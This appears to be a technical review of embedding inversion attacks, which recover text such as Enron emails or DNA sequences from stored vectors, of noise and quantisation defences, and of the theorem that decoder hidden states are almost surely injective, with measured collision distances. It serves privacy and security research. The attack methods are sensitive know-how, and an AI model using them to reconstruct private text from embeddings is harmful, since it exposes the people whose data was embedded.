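On 32-token web passages, ZSinvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60 after nine passes for all four encoders tested. Its F1 for GTR-base was 54, while vec2text reached 99 on the same encoder with Wikipedia text. ZSinvert does not preserve the wording. When it reconstructed a passage about the cost of removing a 45-foot tree, the height and the $450 price were correct but the sentence was built differently. The correction model raised F1 by more than 22 points for GTR-base but lowered the cosine similarity to the target from 0.94 to 0.87,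 as expected, since it does not use the vector. ZSinvert's F1 stayed near 50 for texts from 16 to 128 tokens, unlike vec2text's, perhaps because the gist of a text is lost more slowly with length than its exact words.

For a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues inverted embeddings of emails from Enron, the defunct energy company, and asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. It answered yes for 82 to 92% of them, depending on the encoder. This criterion is lenient, and they don't report how often GPT-4 answers yes for unrelated text, but their examples do support the claim that embeddings leak information. The reconstruction of a message about St. Lucie County, printing and a picture that makes money was in broken English but mentioned all three.

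ZSinvert needs many fewer encoder queries than vec2text, as Zhang and colleagues say, but only for a handful of texts. Keeping 30 fragments and trying 30 tokens for each takes 900 queries per token, or about 29,000 for one pass over 32 tokens and about 260,000 for nine passes. Vec2text takes millions of queries to train, but then needs at most a few thousand per text. By this count, an attacker with a few dozen texts from the same encoder would use fewer queries by training vec2text. ZSinvert suits someone with a few vectors from an encoder for which no inverter exists.

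### Noise and rounding as defences

Morris and colleagues tested the simplest defence, which is to add random noise to every number in the vector before storing it:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

ε is drawn separately for each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. They also measured retrieval quality, since the embeddings still have to work for search. Their score, NDCG@10, is higher when the relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results. Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert at the same noise levels. The figures below are all for GTR-base. The second column is calculated for a vector of length one with 768 entries.

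| Noise λ | Cosine similarity of noisy and clean vector | Retrieval score | vec2text, BLEU | ZSinvert, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

At λ = 0.01, search still works but vec2text fails. A plausible reason is that the noise lowers the vector's cosine similarity with its original to 0.96 (second column), which is enough to hide details. In the Nabo Gass example, getting the day, the town and the comma right raised the similarity just from 0.99 to 1. ZSinvert recovered only the gist, which the noise must preserve for search to work. The noise hurt ZSinvert only at λ = 0.1, where the embeddings were also useless for retrieval.

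The noise results for vec2text also overstate how well noise protects the text, because Morris and colleagues attacked noisy vectors with models trained on clean ones. They say that training with noise might recover more. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack, in which the attacker first trains a network to clean the vectors and then trains the inverter and corrector on the cleaned versions.

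Seputis and colleagues confirmed the trend for noise on five collections, then tried quantisation, storing each number in 8 bits. In one version, they divided every entry by the vector's largest entry, multiplied by 127 and rounded to a whole number. Retrieval scores changed by at most 0.005. Vec2text's BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments and from 63.1 to 20.7 on nutrition texts, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions. A second rounding scheme gave nearly the same figures. They recommend quantisation over noise because, unlike noise, it has no λ to tune.

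That fall is oddly large. If the largest entry in a vector is 0.2, rounding to 8 bits introduces a typical error of about 0.0005 per entry, half the noise level that reduced vec2text's BLEU by only a tenth. Perhaps some GTR vectors have one very large entry, which would make the rounding coarser, but the study does not examine this. Seputis and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the rounding scheme could train on rounded vectors. Relying on 8-bit storage for protection would be premature until someone has tested that attack.

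### When the encoder is unknown or out of reach

Vec2text and ZSinvert both need to query the encoder that made the vectors. An attacker without that access can instead translate the vectors into the embedding space of an encoder they control and invert them there. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes an early method of this type, which trains a substitute encoder on a leaked set of texts and their embeddings.

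ALGEN, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs far fewer leaked pairs. The attacker first trains a decoder on 150,000 public texts to invert embeddings from their own encoder. To connect the victim's vectors to it, they look for the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖e_A,i − e_V,i W‖²

where e_V,i and e_A,i are the victim's and the attacker's embeddings of the same leaked text i. This is ordinary least squares, which has a formula for its solution, so the step involves no training. Chen and colleagues measured the result by Rouge-L, a score out of 100 for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 pairs it was 41 for both OpenAI models they tried, ada-002 and text-embedding-3-large. Vec2text trained on the same 1,000 pairs stayed below 20 on the open encoders. The decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so most of the remaining error comes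 from the decoder and not from the matrix.

Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they say that a single leaked pair is enough for a partially successful attack. With one pair, least squares produces a matrix that maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder receives almost no information about which text it is inverting. The Rouge-L score with one pair was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. With 30 pairs the score passed 20, and the attack works from that point on. They also tested several defences and report that none was effective.

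*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no pairs of texts and vectors from the unknown encoder. The attacker has a large collection of the encoder's vectors, can't query it, and knows only something general about the texts, such as that they are in English. The method relies on a conjecture that different encoders arrange texts in much the same pattern. If so, the pattern alone should be enough to align two encoders' spaces, as one can align two maps of the same coast without place names.

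The vec2vec method trains a translator F₁ from the unknown embedding space to a known one, and a translator F₂ back. The training has four requirements. Each vector should stay intact when the network maps it back to its own space. Translated vectors should be hard to tell from genuine ones, as judged by a separate network trained to distinguish them. Translating a vector x to the other space and back should give a result F₂(F₁(x)) close to x. Translated vectors should also have the same similarities to one another as the originals did. The main experiments used embeddings of a million passages from each space, with no passage in common.

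The test of the translations was whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings was the one for the same text. This match was correct for 82 to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of encoders. GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on BERT, and among them the untranslated vectors already found the right match at least 99% of the time, so high scores for those pairs are little evidence that the translation works. For the other pairs, the untranslated vectors never found the right match. Accuracy was much lower on medical records than on the Wikipedia-based texts of the training set, at 60% from an encoder called Granite to GTR and 1% from GTR to E5.

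In the main tests, the translated vectors had average cosine similarities between 0.74 and 0.92 with the true ones. Random noise that lowered the similarity to 0.96 was enough to stop vec2text. Translation errors aren't random, so the comparison is loose, but it may explain why Jha and colleagues claim only that the translated vectors keep enough information to classify documents and infer their attributes, not to recover the exact text.

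Later work has simplified both parts of the approach. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the networks with linear maps. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs but does query the victim's encoder. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker updates a linear map between the two embedding spaces as the encoder returns their embeddings.

### Commercial embedding models in 2026

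The encoders in most of these studies date from 2021 to 2023. Elaasar and Lopes trained the vec2text pipeline from scratch for two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base as a reference. They used 8.8 million web passages, and each commercial model took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. For testing they took 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long so that length would not distort the comparison. Elaasar and Lopes ran at most five rounds of correction without beam search. These are the percentages of exact matches, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

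| Text | GTR-base (768 numbers) | mistral-embed (1,024) | text-embedding-3-small (1,536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

In every row, the attack recovered more text from the newer commercial models than from the old one. The columns are also in order of vector length, but Elaasar and Lopes do not attribute the difference to length. The models also differ in training data and objective, and on paraphrased instructions GTR-base had a higher BLEU than mistral-embed (24.4 against 13.8) despite its shorter vectors. Measuring the effect of dimension would require shortening the vectors of a single model and repeating the attack, which they did not do.

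The health-related texts are prompts that contain words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not medical records. Many probably follow stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), which would make them easy to complete. The study also has no control in which the models run without the embedding. This hardly affects the exact matches, because a model is very unlikely to guess a 70-character sentence without the embedding. It does affect BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning on which all the prose scored above 87 out of 100, because we don't know how high a fluent but unrelated sentence would score. In one printed example, a model reconstructed a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults as one about symptoms and treatment.

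The low percentages also do not mean that exact recovery has become harder since 2023. On Wikipedia passages, the attack recovered the exact text from 9.0% of GTR-base embeddings, against 92% in the original study of the same encoder. But the original study trained its attack models on Wikipedia itself, for 100 passes over the data instead of two, and its search used a beam and ran ten times as many rounds. The 47.4% comes from a small search on a current commercial model, and more search would probably raise it.

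The same weakness exists outside language. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) trained decoders to invert averaged embeddings from three models of DNA sequences. They scored each reconstruction by how few single-letter edits separate it from the original, where 1 means identical and random guessing gives 0.34 to 0.44. For the model Evo 2, the score was nearly 1.00 at 15 letters and 0.67 at 100. For DNABERT-2 it was never above 0.56. They then tried to identify one person among 1,000 from reconstructed 25-letter stretches at known places in the genome where people commonly differ. With Evo 2 embeddings, identification was 99% accurate using 32 stretches. With DNABERT-2 embeddings, it reached that accuracy using 256, even though about half of each reconstruction was wrong.

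## Why decoder language models almost surely give different prompts different hidden states

Testing an inverter can't establish that every text has its own vector, because untested texts could still share one. In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues published a proof that decoder models almost surely give different prompts different hidden states, for all prompts up to a length limit. The proof holds in exact arithmetic, under assumptions that real training only partly meets.

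### The theorem

Before anything random happens, one chooses:

- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length K
- a decoder whose hidden states have at least four numbers, with at least one attention head in every layer and only real-analytic components (a strong form of smoothness, defined below)
- a probability distribution with a density for the starting parameters, such as a normal distribution
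- a finite number T of gradient-descent steps, with the training examples and a step size between 0 and 1 for each

Now draw the starting parameters θ₀ at random and train for T steps, which gives θ_T. With probability one over the draw, all pairs of different prompts s and t of at most K tokens satisfy

r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(t; θ_T)

where r(s; θ) is the last-token state of prompt s after the final layer of a model with parameters θ. A prompt here is a sequence of tokens, so two token sequences that spell the same text count as different prompts.

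A distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, spreads its probability over a continuous range, so any set with zero volume, including any single point, has probability zero. A gradient-descent step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and ∇L(θ) lists the slopes of the loss L in each parameter. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which for a single correct next token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token.

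### Two fixed prompts, varying parameters

Some parts of a transformer, such as layer normalisation, are not injective, so they might map two prompts to the same hidden state. To address this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts, treat the parameters as the variable, and ask how many parameter values make the two last-token states equal.

Suppose a toy model has a single parameter θ, and its last-token state is θ for one prompt and θ² for another. The two states are equal only when θ is 0 or 1. If θ comes from a normal distribution, the probability that it is exactly 0 or 1 is zero.

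Nobody can solve the corresponding equation for a model with billions of parameters, so the proof instead uses the fact that the formula for the state is real-analytic. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … around every point. Polynomials, the exponential function and tanh are real-analytic, but the absolute value is not, because it has a kink at zero.

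With the prompt held fixed, every operation in the decoder is a real-analytic function of the parameters:

- Looking up an embedding selects a row of parameters.
- Attention scores are sums of products, and therefore polynomials.
- Softmax divides exponentials by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero.
- Layer normalisation divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small positive constant. Without ε, a vector with equal entries would cause a division by zero.
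- The feed-forward blocks of most current models use smooth curves such as GELU.

Code usually stops a position from attending to later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which is not a real number. Nikolaou and colleagues use an equivalent formula that multiplies the exponentials for later positions by zero and divides the rest by their sum. That sum is positive because each position can attend to itself. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. The last-token state is therefore analytic in the parameters.

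### Zero everywhere or almost nowhere

For two prompts s and t, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their last-token states. This function is analytic too, and it is zero exactly where the prompts collide. In the toy model it is θ²(1 − θ)².

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, one with no length, area or volume. For one variable, suppose that infinitely many zeros accumulate at a point, as they do if the function is zero on an interval. If the power series around that point had a non-zero term, the lowest such term would dominate close to the point, and the function would have no other zeros there. So every term is zero, and the function is zero in a whole neighbourhood of the point. Repeating the argument at the edge of that neighbourhood extends this to the whole line. A function that is not zero everywhere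 can therefore only have isolated zeros, which have no length.

To extend the result to two variables, suppose f(x, y) is non-zero at some point. Then f has only isolated zeros along the horizontal line through that point. For every x other than those of these zeros, f is non-zero somewhere on the vertical line at x, so its zeros on that line are also isolated. The zeros on almost every vertical line therefore have total length zero, and integrating over x shows that the whole zero set has area zero. Repeating the argument adds one parameter at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues take the general result from Boris Mityagin.

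Smoothness alone would not be enough. The function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and 0 for all other x has derivatives of every order, yet is zero on half the line.

### A setting that separates the prompts

The proof must still show that h is not zero everywhere, because for some architectures it is. For example, a one-layer decoder with no information about position gives the prompts "Ann saw Bob today" and "Bob saw Ann today" the same last-token state for every choice of parameters, however large its hidden dimension. In both prompts, attention at the last position computes a weighted sum of the same four vectors with the same weights.

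The decoder in the theorem adds a learned position vector to each embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues show that for any two different prompts, at least one parameter setting of such a decoder gives different last-token states. One such setting is enough for the proof, even if it doesn't resemble a trained model.

If the prompts have different last tokens, as in "The cat sat down" and "The cat sat up", we can set all parameters in the layers to zero. Each layer then adds nothing, so the last-token state is the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If we also set the position vectors to zero and give "down" and "up" different embeddings, the two states differ. If the prompts have different lengths, we can keep the layers at zero, set the embeddings to zero, and give the two final positions different vectors.

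If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, the difference lies earlier and attention has to carry it to the end. Take "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down". Choose three vectors e, p and q of length one, at right angles to each other, each with entries that sum to zero. Such a trio exists only if the vectors have at least four entries, which is where the theorem's minimum comes from. Let e be the embedding of "cat" and of "down", and give every other token a zero embedding. Let p be the vector for position 2 and q the vector for position 4. The inputs to the first layer are then:

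| Position | "The cat sat down" | "The dog sat down" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | e + p | p |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | e + q | e + q |

Because the entries sum to zero, layer normalisation only rescales these vectors. We then switch on a single attention head in the first layer. Its score for a pair of positions is a constant times the amount of e at the attending position times the amount of p at the position it attends to. The head then copies the amount of e. For position 4, only position 2 has a non-zero score.

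If the constant is set so that position 2 scores 3.3 in the "cat" prompt, the exponential of its score is about 27. The other three positions score 0, which gives an exponential of 1 each, so position 2 receives a weight of 27/30, or 0.9. Taking the amount of e in a rescaled e + p as one unit, the head outputs 0.9 units from position 2 and 1/30 from position 4 itself, about 0.93 in total. In the "dog" prompt, position 2 receives even more weight, about 0.97, because layer normalisation scales a lone p up by a factor of √2. But position 2 contains no e there, so the head outputs about 0.01 units, all from position 4. The head adds its output to the last-token state and the remaining layers add nothing, so the two states differ.

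The printed construction fails when the mismatched token in the second prompt is also the shared last token, as in "The cat sat down" and "The down sat down". Both prompts then have e + p at position 2. Swapping the two prompts' roles fixes this, because "cat" then gets a zero embedding and "down" keeps e.

So h is not identically zero, and the two prompts have the same hidden state only on a set of parameters with measure zero. A randomly initialized model therefore gives them different hidden states with probability one.

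### What gradient descent does to the distribution

Training moves the parameters away from their random initial values over many steps, in directions that depend on the training data, so they might end up in the collision set even though that set has zero volume.

The toy model shows how this could happen. If its loss is θ²/2, the slope is θ, and a step of size η turns θ into (1 − η)θ. With η = 0.1, the step ends at 0 only if it starts at 0, and at 1 only if it starts at about 1.11, so there are still just two bad starting values. With η = 1, the step sends every θ to 0, where the two prompts collide.

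A step size below 1 does not always prevent this. With the loss 5θ², a step size of 0.1 also sends every θ to 0. The proof has to exclude steps that flatten regions of parameter space, which it can identify using the Jacobian determinant of a step, the factor by which the step scales a small volume around θ. In the toy model with loss θ²/2, this determinant is 1 − η. For a model with many parameters, it is the determinant of I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

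This determinant is again an analytic function of θ, so it is zero everywhere or almost nowhere, and one point where it is non-zero settles which. Nikolaou and colleagues choose the point where all parameters are zero. There the only second derivatives that remain link the matrix that produces the final scores to the shift that the last layer normalisation adds. With d numbers per hidden state, the determinant comes to

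(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ

where w is the vector of equal probabilities for all tokens minus the vector of correct probabilities. If one token is correct and the vocabulary has n entries, ‖w‖² is 1 − 1/n. The determinant is therefore positive for every η below 1. Larger step sizes would mostly work too, since at this point only a value just above 1 makes the determinant zero. The limit on the step size is convenient for the proof and costs nothing in practice.

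One lemma in the published calculation is false as stated. It implies that the mixed second derivative of the function xy is 0 at the origin, but it is 1. The result still holds because the normalised hidden state is zero when all parameters are zero, which makes the terms that the lemma wrongly discards vanish.

Where the determinant is non-zero, the inverse function theorem gives a small region around each point in which the step has a smooth inverse. Within that region, the starting points that end in a set of zero volume also have zero volume. Countably many of these regions cover all the points with non-zero determinant, and a countable union of zero-volume sets has zero volume. The points where the determinant is zero also have zero volume. So almost no starting point ends in the collision set after one step, and repeating the argument extends this to any finite number of steps.

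The theorem requires the step sizes to be fixed before θ is drawn. In the toy model, someone who saw θ first could make the prompts collide whenever θ is above 1, because a step size of 1 − 1/θ leads exactly to 1, where the collision occurs. With θ = 4, for example, that step size is 0.75. The training examples, however, can be selected as adversarially as one likes, according to a corollary by Nikolaou and colleagues. If the training set is finite, T steps can use the examples in only finitely many orders. Each order has a set of bad starting points with zero volume, so together these sets also have zero volume.

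The number of training steps must also be finite. With η = 0.1, the toy parameter shrinks by a tenth at every step and approaches 0 without reaching it, so a collision occurs only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

### From one pair to all prompts

The argument so far covers a single pair of prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 5 × 10^35 pairs of four-token prompts, and each pair has its own collision set. Since each set has probability zero, so does their union. This works only because the probabilities are exactly zero. If each pair collided with probability 10^−30, the same sum would give an upper bound of about 500,000, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

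Because the number of prompts is finite, the smallest distance between the last-token states of any two different prompts is greater than zero. With infinitely many prompts, the states could all be distinct and still come arbitrarily close.

### Earlier layers

An earlier paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), assumed injectivity for an argument about interpretability methods. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it also proved that randomly initialised transformers are almost surely injective with respect to the whole hidden-state matrix. In such a model, if two prompts differ at some position, their hidden states at that position differ. For example, "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" have different hidden states at "cat" and "dog", but could still have the same hidden state at "down". The result doesn't extend to trained models.

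Nikolaou and colleagues extend the result to last-token states at earlier layers by cutting the model off after the chosen layer and applying the same argument to what remains. They need this step because injectivity of the final last-token state doesn't imply injectivity at earlier layers. The last-token state at layer 12 depends on the hidden states of all the tokens at layer 11, so two prompts could have the same last-token state at layer 11 and different ones at layer 12.

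Mikael von Strauss shows in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that each layer falls into one of two cases. Either no parameter setting makes the model injective at that layer, or the settings that do form an open and dense set. "Open" means that an injective model stays injective under any small enough change to its parameters. "Dense" means that every model with a collision, where two different prompts have the same hidden state at that layer, has injective models arbitrarily close to it.

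He also replaces gradient descent with a more general condition, that each training step sends almost no starting points into any given set of zero volume. Any training method that meets this condition preserves injectivity at all layers.

### Output probabilities and answers

Softmax, which is applied between the last-token state and the output, can also lose information. For example, it turns the scores (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into the same probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) nevertheless extends the injectivity result to output probabilities. These are also analytic functions of the parameters, so the same reasoning applies if two prompts give different probabilities for at least one parameter setting. A suitable final matrix provides such a setting by turning a difference between hidden states into a difference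 between scores.

Hu and colleagues use this to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that don't visibly contain it. In their set-up, a "teacher" model answers unrelated queries while following a hidden instruction s*, such as one to love cats. They then take the same model without the instruction, put a candidate instruction s in its place and compute the average loss on the teacher's answers:

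average loss = constant + average of KL(p(answer | query, s*) ‖ p(answer | query, s))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. Since different instructions almost surely give different distributions, only the true instruction minimizes the average KL divergence over unlimited data. Real datasets are finite and often filtered, so Hu and colleagues treat the result as a reason to search for approximate instructions.

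The ChatGPT screenshots that people posted against the theorem concern the map from text to text, which is not injective. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can begin its answer in at most 32,000 ways, so if it always picks the most probable token, many prompts must share the same first token. The prompts merge when the model picks that token, but before then one may give "yes" a probability of 0.913 and another 0.914.

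### Where the proof does not apply

The proof no longer applies when one of its assumptions fails, but this doesn't necessarily cause a collision, where two prompts have the same hidden state. The blog post with the same title as the paper overlooks this when it concludes that models with ReLU or quantisation will not be injective. How close a model comes to a collision depends on which assumption fails.

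If two vocabulary entries have the same embedding, prompts that differ only in which of the two they contain have the same hidden states. Random initialization has probability zero of producing identical embeddings, and Nikolaou and colleagues think only deliberate engineering would cause them. But a developer could cause them by accident, by adding new entries to a trained model's vocabulary and giving them all the same vector.

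The activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it has a kink at zero and is not analytic. If the toy states were ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), they would be equal for every negative θ, which is half of the line. In a transformer, the additions around each block can still carry the difference, so the states need not collide. Von Strauss expects that a different branch of mathematics could extend the result to ReLU, but he doesn't do this. Most recent models use smooth activation functions, and Nikolaou and colleagues check these one by one.

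Some training methods clip parameters, forcing them back into a fixed range. If the toy model limits θ to values between −1 and 1, every θ above 1 ends up at exactly 1, where the prompts collide. With a standard normal start, this happens 16% of the time. Von Strauss also lists gradient clipping as outside his analysis, but it is a milder departure because it shortens a step without moving many parameter values to the same place.

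Low-precision training, which rounds parameters after each step, has a similar effect to clipping. If the toy model rounds θ to the nearest quarter, all values between −0.125 and 0.125 become 0. The toy model greatly overstates the risk, though, because a collision in a real model requires hundreds or thousands of entries in the two hidden states to match at once.

The theorem requires the starting parameters to have a joint probability density. In common practice, only the weight matrices start at random, while biases start at exactly 0 and the scale factors in layer normalisation at exactly 1. Injectivity at the start of training still follows, because one can hold these values fixed and vary only the weights, and the separating settings above work with them. The argument about training is harder to repair. After a step, the possible parameter values form a surface with zero volume in the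 full parameter space, and such a surface could in principle lie inside the collision set. That would be surprising, but the published proof doesn't rule it out.

Developers train most large models with variants of Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers plain gradient descent, on single examples or batches. Von Strauss says Adam also preserves injectivity, but he justifies this with the Jacobian I − ηH, which is the Jacobian of plain gradient descent. His claim is plausible, but it needs a separate calculation for Adam.

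Llama, Mistral and many other current models have no learned position vectors. They use rotary embeddings, which change the attention scores according to the distance between two positions but don't change the copied vectors. The separating settings above rely on position vectors, so they don't carry over, and for some pairs of prompts no separating setting exists. For example, suppose one prompt is "the" once and another is "the" twice, with nothing before them. All positions start with the same vector. Attention weights sum to one, so any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. This holds at each layer, so the two last-token states are equal for every choice of parameters.

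Many models add a start marker before each prompt, which removes this collision. If all attention scores are zero, the marker receives a weight of 1/2 at the end of the shorter prompt and 1/3 at the end of the longer one, so the states can differ. In von Strauss's terms, a rotary model without a marker is never injective on the full set of prompts, though it may be injective if repetitive prompts are excluded. For rotary models with a marker, the theorem is very likely true, but the printed proof would need new settings that separate the prompts.

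### Whether the result is surprising

According to the same blog post, the theorem shouldn't be surprising, because a finite set of prompts has so much room in a very high-dimensional space.

This is a fair reply to people who thought the theorem absurd, but it is not a proof. The "Ann saw Bob today" and repeated "the" examples produce collisions even though the hidden space has ample room, because the architecture has symmetries that hold for every parameter value. Showing that no such symmetry remains requires parameter settings that give different prompts different hidden states.

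The dimension of the hidden space also doesn't guarantee that prompts keep different hidden states during training. Gradient descent can push the hidden states of some prompts closer together, since prompts such as "2 + 2 =" and "two plus two equals" call for the same next token. The theorem shows that, almost surely, no finite number of training steps makes them identical.

### Probability one and a particular model

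The theorem gives a probability over random initializations of a model's parameters, so it doesn't prove that any particular model gives different prompts different hidden states. Similarly, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability one, but this doesn't tell us whether a given number is irrational. In fact, every number a computer draws this way is rational, because floating-point numbers are all rational.

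The same is true of language models. A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and a finite set has no volume, so the theorem would still hold if every model ever stored had a collision. Nothing suggests that they do, but the evidence for real models has to come from measurements, so Nikolaou and colleagues ran large searches for collisions.

The theorem also doesn't give the distance between hidden states. If the toy model starts at θ = 0.5 and is trained with a step size of 0.1, its two states are about 0.000013 apart after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, θ is about 10^−46. The states still differ in exact arithmetic, but the usual 32-bit number format would store both as zero.

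## How far apart hidden states lie when numbers have finite precision

The injectivity theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between the hidden states of two different prompts, so rounding could still make them identical. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, its values are 1/128 (about 0.008) apart, so 1.001 and 1.002 both round to 1.

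### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts at random from Wikipedia, two large mixed collections of text, and Python code on GitHub. They ran the prompts through a model, took the last-token state after each layer and compared every state with every other, which makes about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding only if every pair of entries agreed to about one part in 100,000. In their plots they use a distance of 10^−6 as the threshold. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distances were:

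| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest value is a thousand times the threshold. Prompts are hardest to tell apart at the first layer, because the last position has received information from earlier positions only once. Two prompts that end in the same token enter that layer with the same vector at the last position, at least in models such as Llama that don't add position vectors. The rows aren't comparable, since some models have much longer hidden-state vectors than others.

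The figures for Llama are uncertain by a factor of two. A second table, on quantised models, gives full-precision minimum distances for the last layer of 1.274 for Llama, 1.136 for Mistral and 8.780 for Phi-4-mini. None of these matches the first table, which gives 1.274 for Mistral. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from different prompt samples or a misplaced entry. An appendix also gives 1.274 for one of Llama's closest pairs. Both values for Llama are far from a collision, but the smaller one is safer to use in calculations.

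Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among prompts that call for the same answer. They took 10,000 random passages of 50 tokens and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" every time, yet the last-layer states of any two prompts were at least 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama. These minima are larger than those in the table, partly because 10,000 prompts make only 50 million pairs.

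In both Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs in the main search were mostly Python snippets that were identical except that one had extra blank lines at the end.

To search further for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the smallest distances and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again found none in either GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report testing more than 343 billion pairs per model, but that number fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs of continuations per prompt. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 13 billion pairs across the ten prompts.

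The count also suggests that they compared only continuations of the same prompt. These should be relatively easy to tell apart, because they end in different tokens and the last token's vector feeds directly into the last-token state. A harder test would have been to append the same token to two of the close prompts and compare the resulting states. Still, their comparison is the one that matters for recovering a prompt token by token.

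### How much error the distances tolerate

The separation margin of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two of them at a given layer:

m = min ‖F(s) − F(t)‖ over all pairs of different prompts s and t

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss proves that the last-token states of different prompts stay distinct if each state's error is less than half the smallest distance between any two of them, and that no larger error bound guarantees this in general.

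If an error moves each state by at most r, two states that were at least m apart remain at least m − 2r apart, because each can move at most r towards the other. This bound is positive if r is less than m/2. For the other half of the claim, moving the closest pair of states to the midpoint between them moves each by exactly m/2 and makes them collide.

Rounding is an error of this kind. If the available values are a step δ apart, rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2. For a state with d entries, the total distance moved is at most √d × δ/2. This is less than m/2 whenever

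δ < m/√d

Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the square root of 4,096 is 64. With the table's margin of 0.62, the step must be below 0.62/64, or about 0.0097. The bf16 format meets this condition for entries between −2 and 2, where its steps are at most 0.0078. Between 2 and 4 the step is 0.0156, so the guarantee doesn't cover states with entries outside the range from −2 to 2.

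Two states can stay distinct even when the condition is broken, because rounding merges them only if they match in all 4,096 entries afterward. Suppose the difference of 0.62 is spread evenly, so that the states differ by 0.0097 in each entry, and the step is 0.1, ten times the safe limit. In each entry, the two states' values then have about a 10% chance of rounding differently. If the entries behaved independently, the chance of all of them matching would be about 10^−181. Collisions are much more likely when the step is so large that most entries round to zero.

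### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Quantisation can apply to a model's weights or its activations, but only quantising the activations rounds the hidden states directly. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which usually still computes its hidden states in 16 or 32 bits. Two inputs to this model would share a hidden state only if the new weights happened to map them to the same one. The theorem doesn't rule this out for any weights that a computer can store.

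Nikolaou and colleagues measured three models with rounded weights and found no collisions. These are the smallest distances in the last layer:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The minimum distance more than doubles with 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights it does so only for Phi-4-mini, growing by a factor of 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral. The paper's statement that quantisation more than doubles the distance is therefore too broad. Two larger models were also tested with 4-bit weights, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-70B. Their last-layer minima were 8.759 and 3.975, but without full-precision figures we can't tell whether the distances grew. The larger distances may only mean that the quantised models have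 longer vectors, and the paper doesn't report vector lengths. More importantly, exact search still recovers prompts from models with 4-bit weights, as the next section describes.

Von Strauss ran 100,000 film reviews and web texts, cut to a common length, through Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In bf16, no two prompts had identical last-token states at any layer. He then rounded the stored states. For each layer, he found the largest absolute value R of any entry across all prompts and divided the range from −R to R into 255 equal steps for 8-bit storage or 15 for 4-bit storage.

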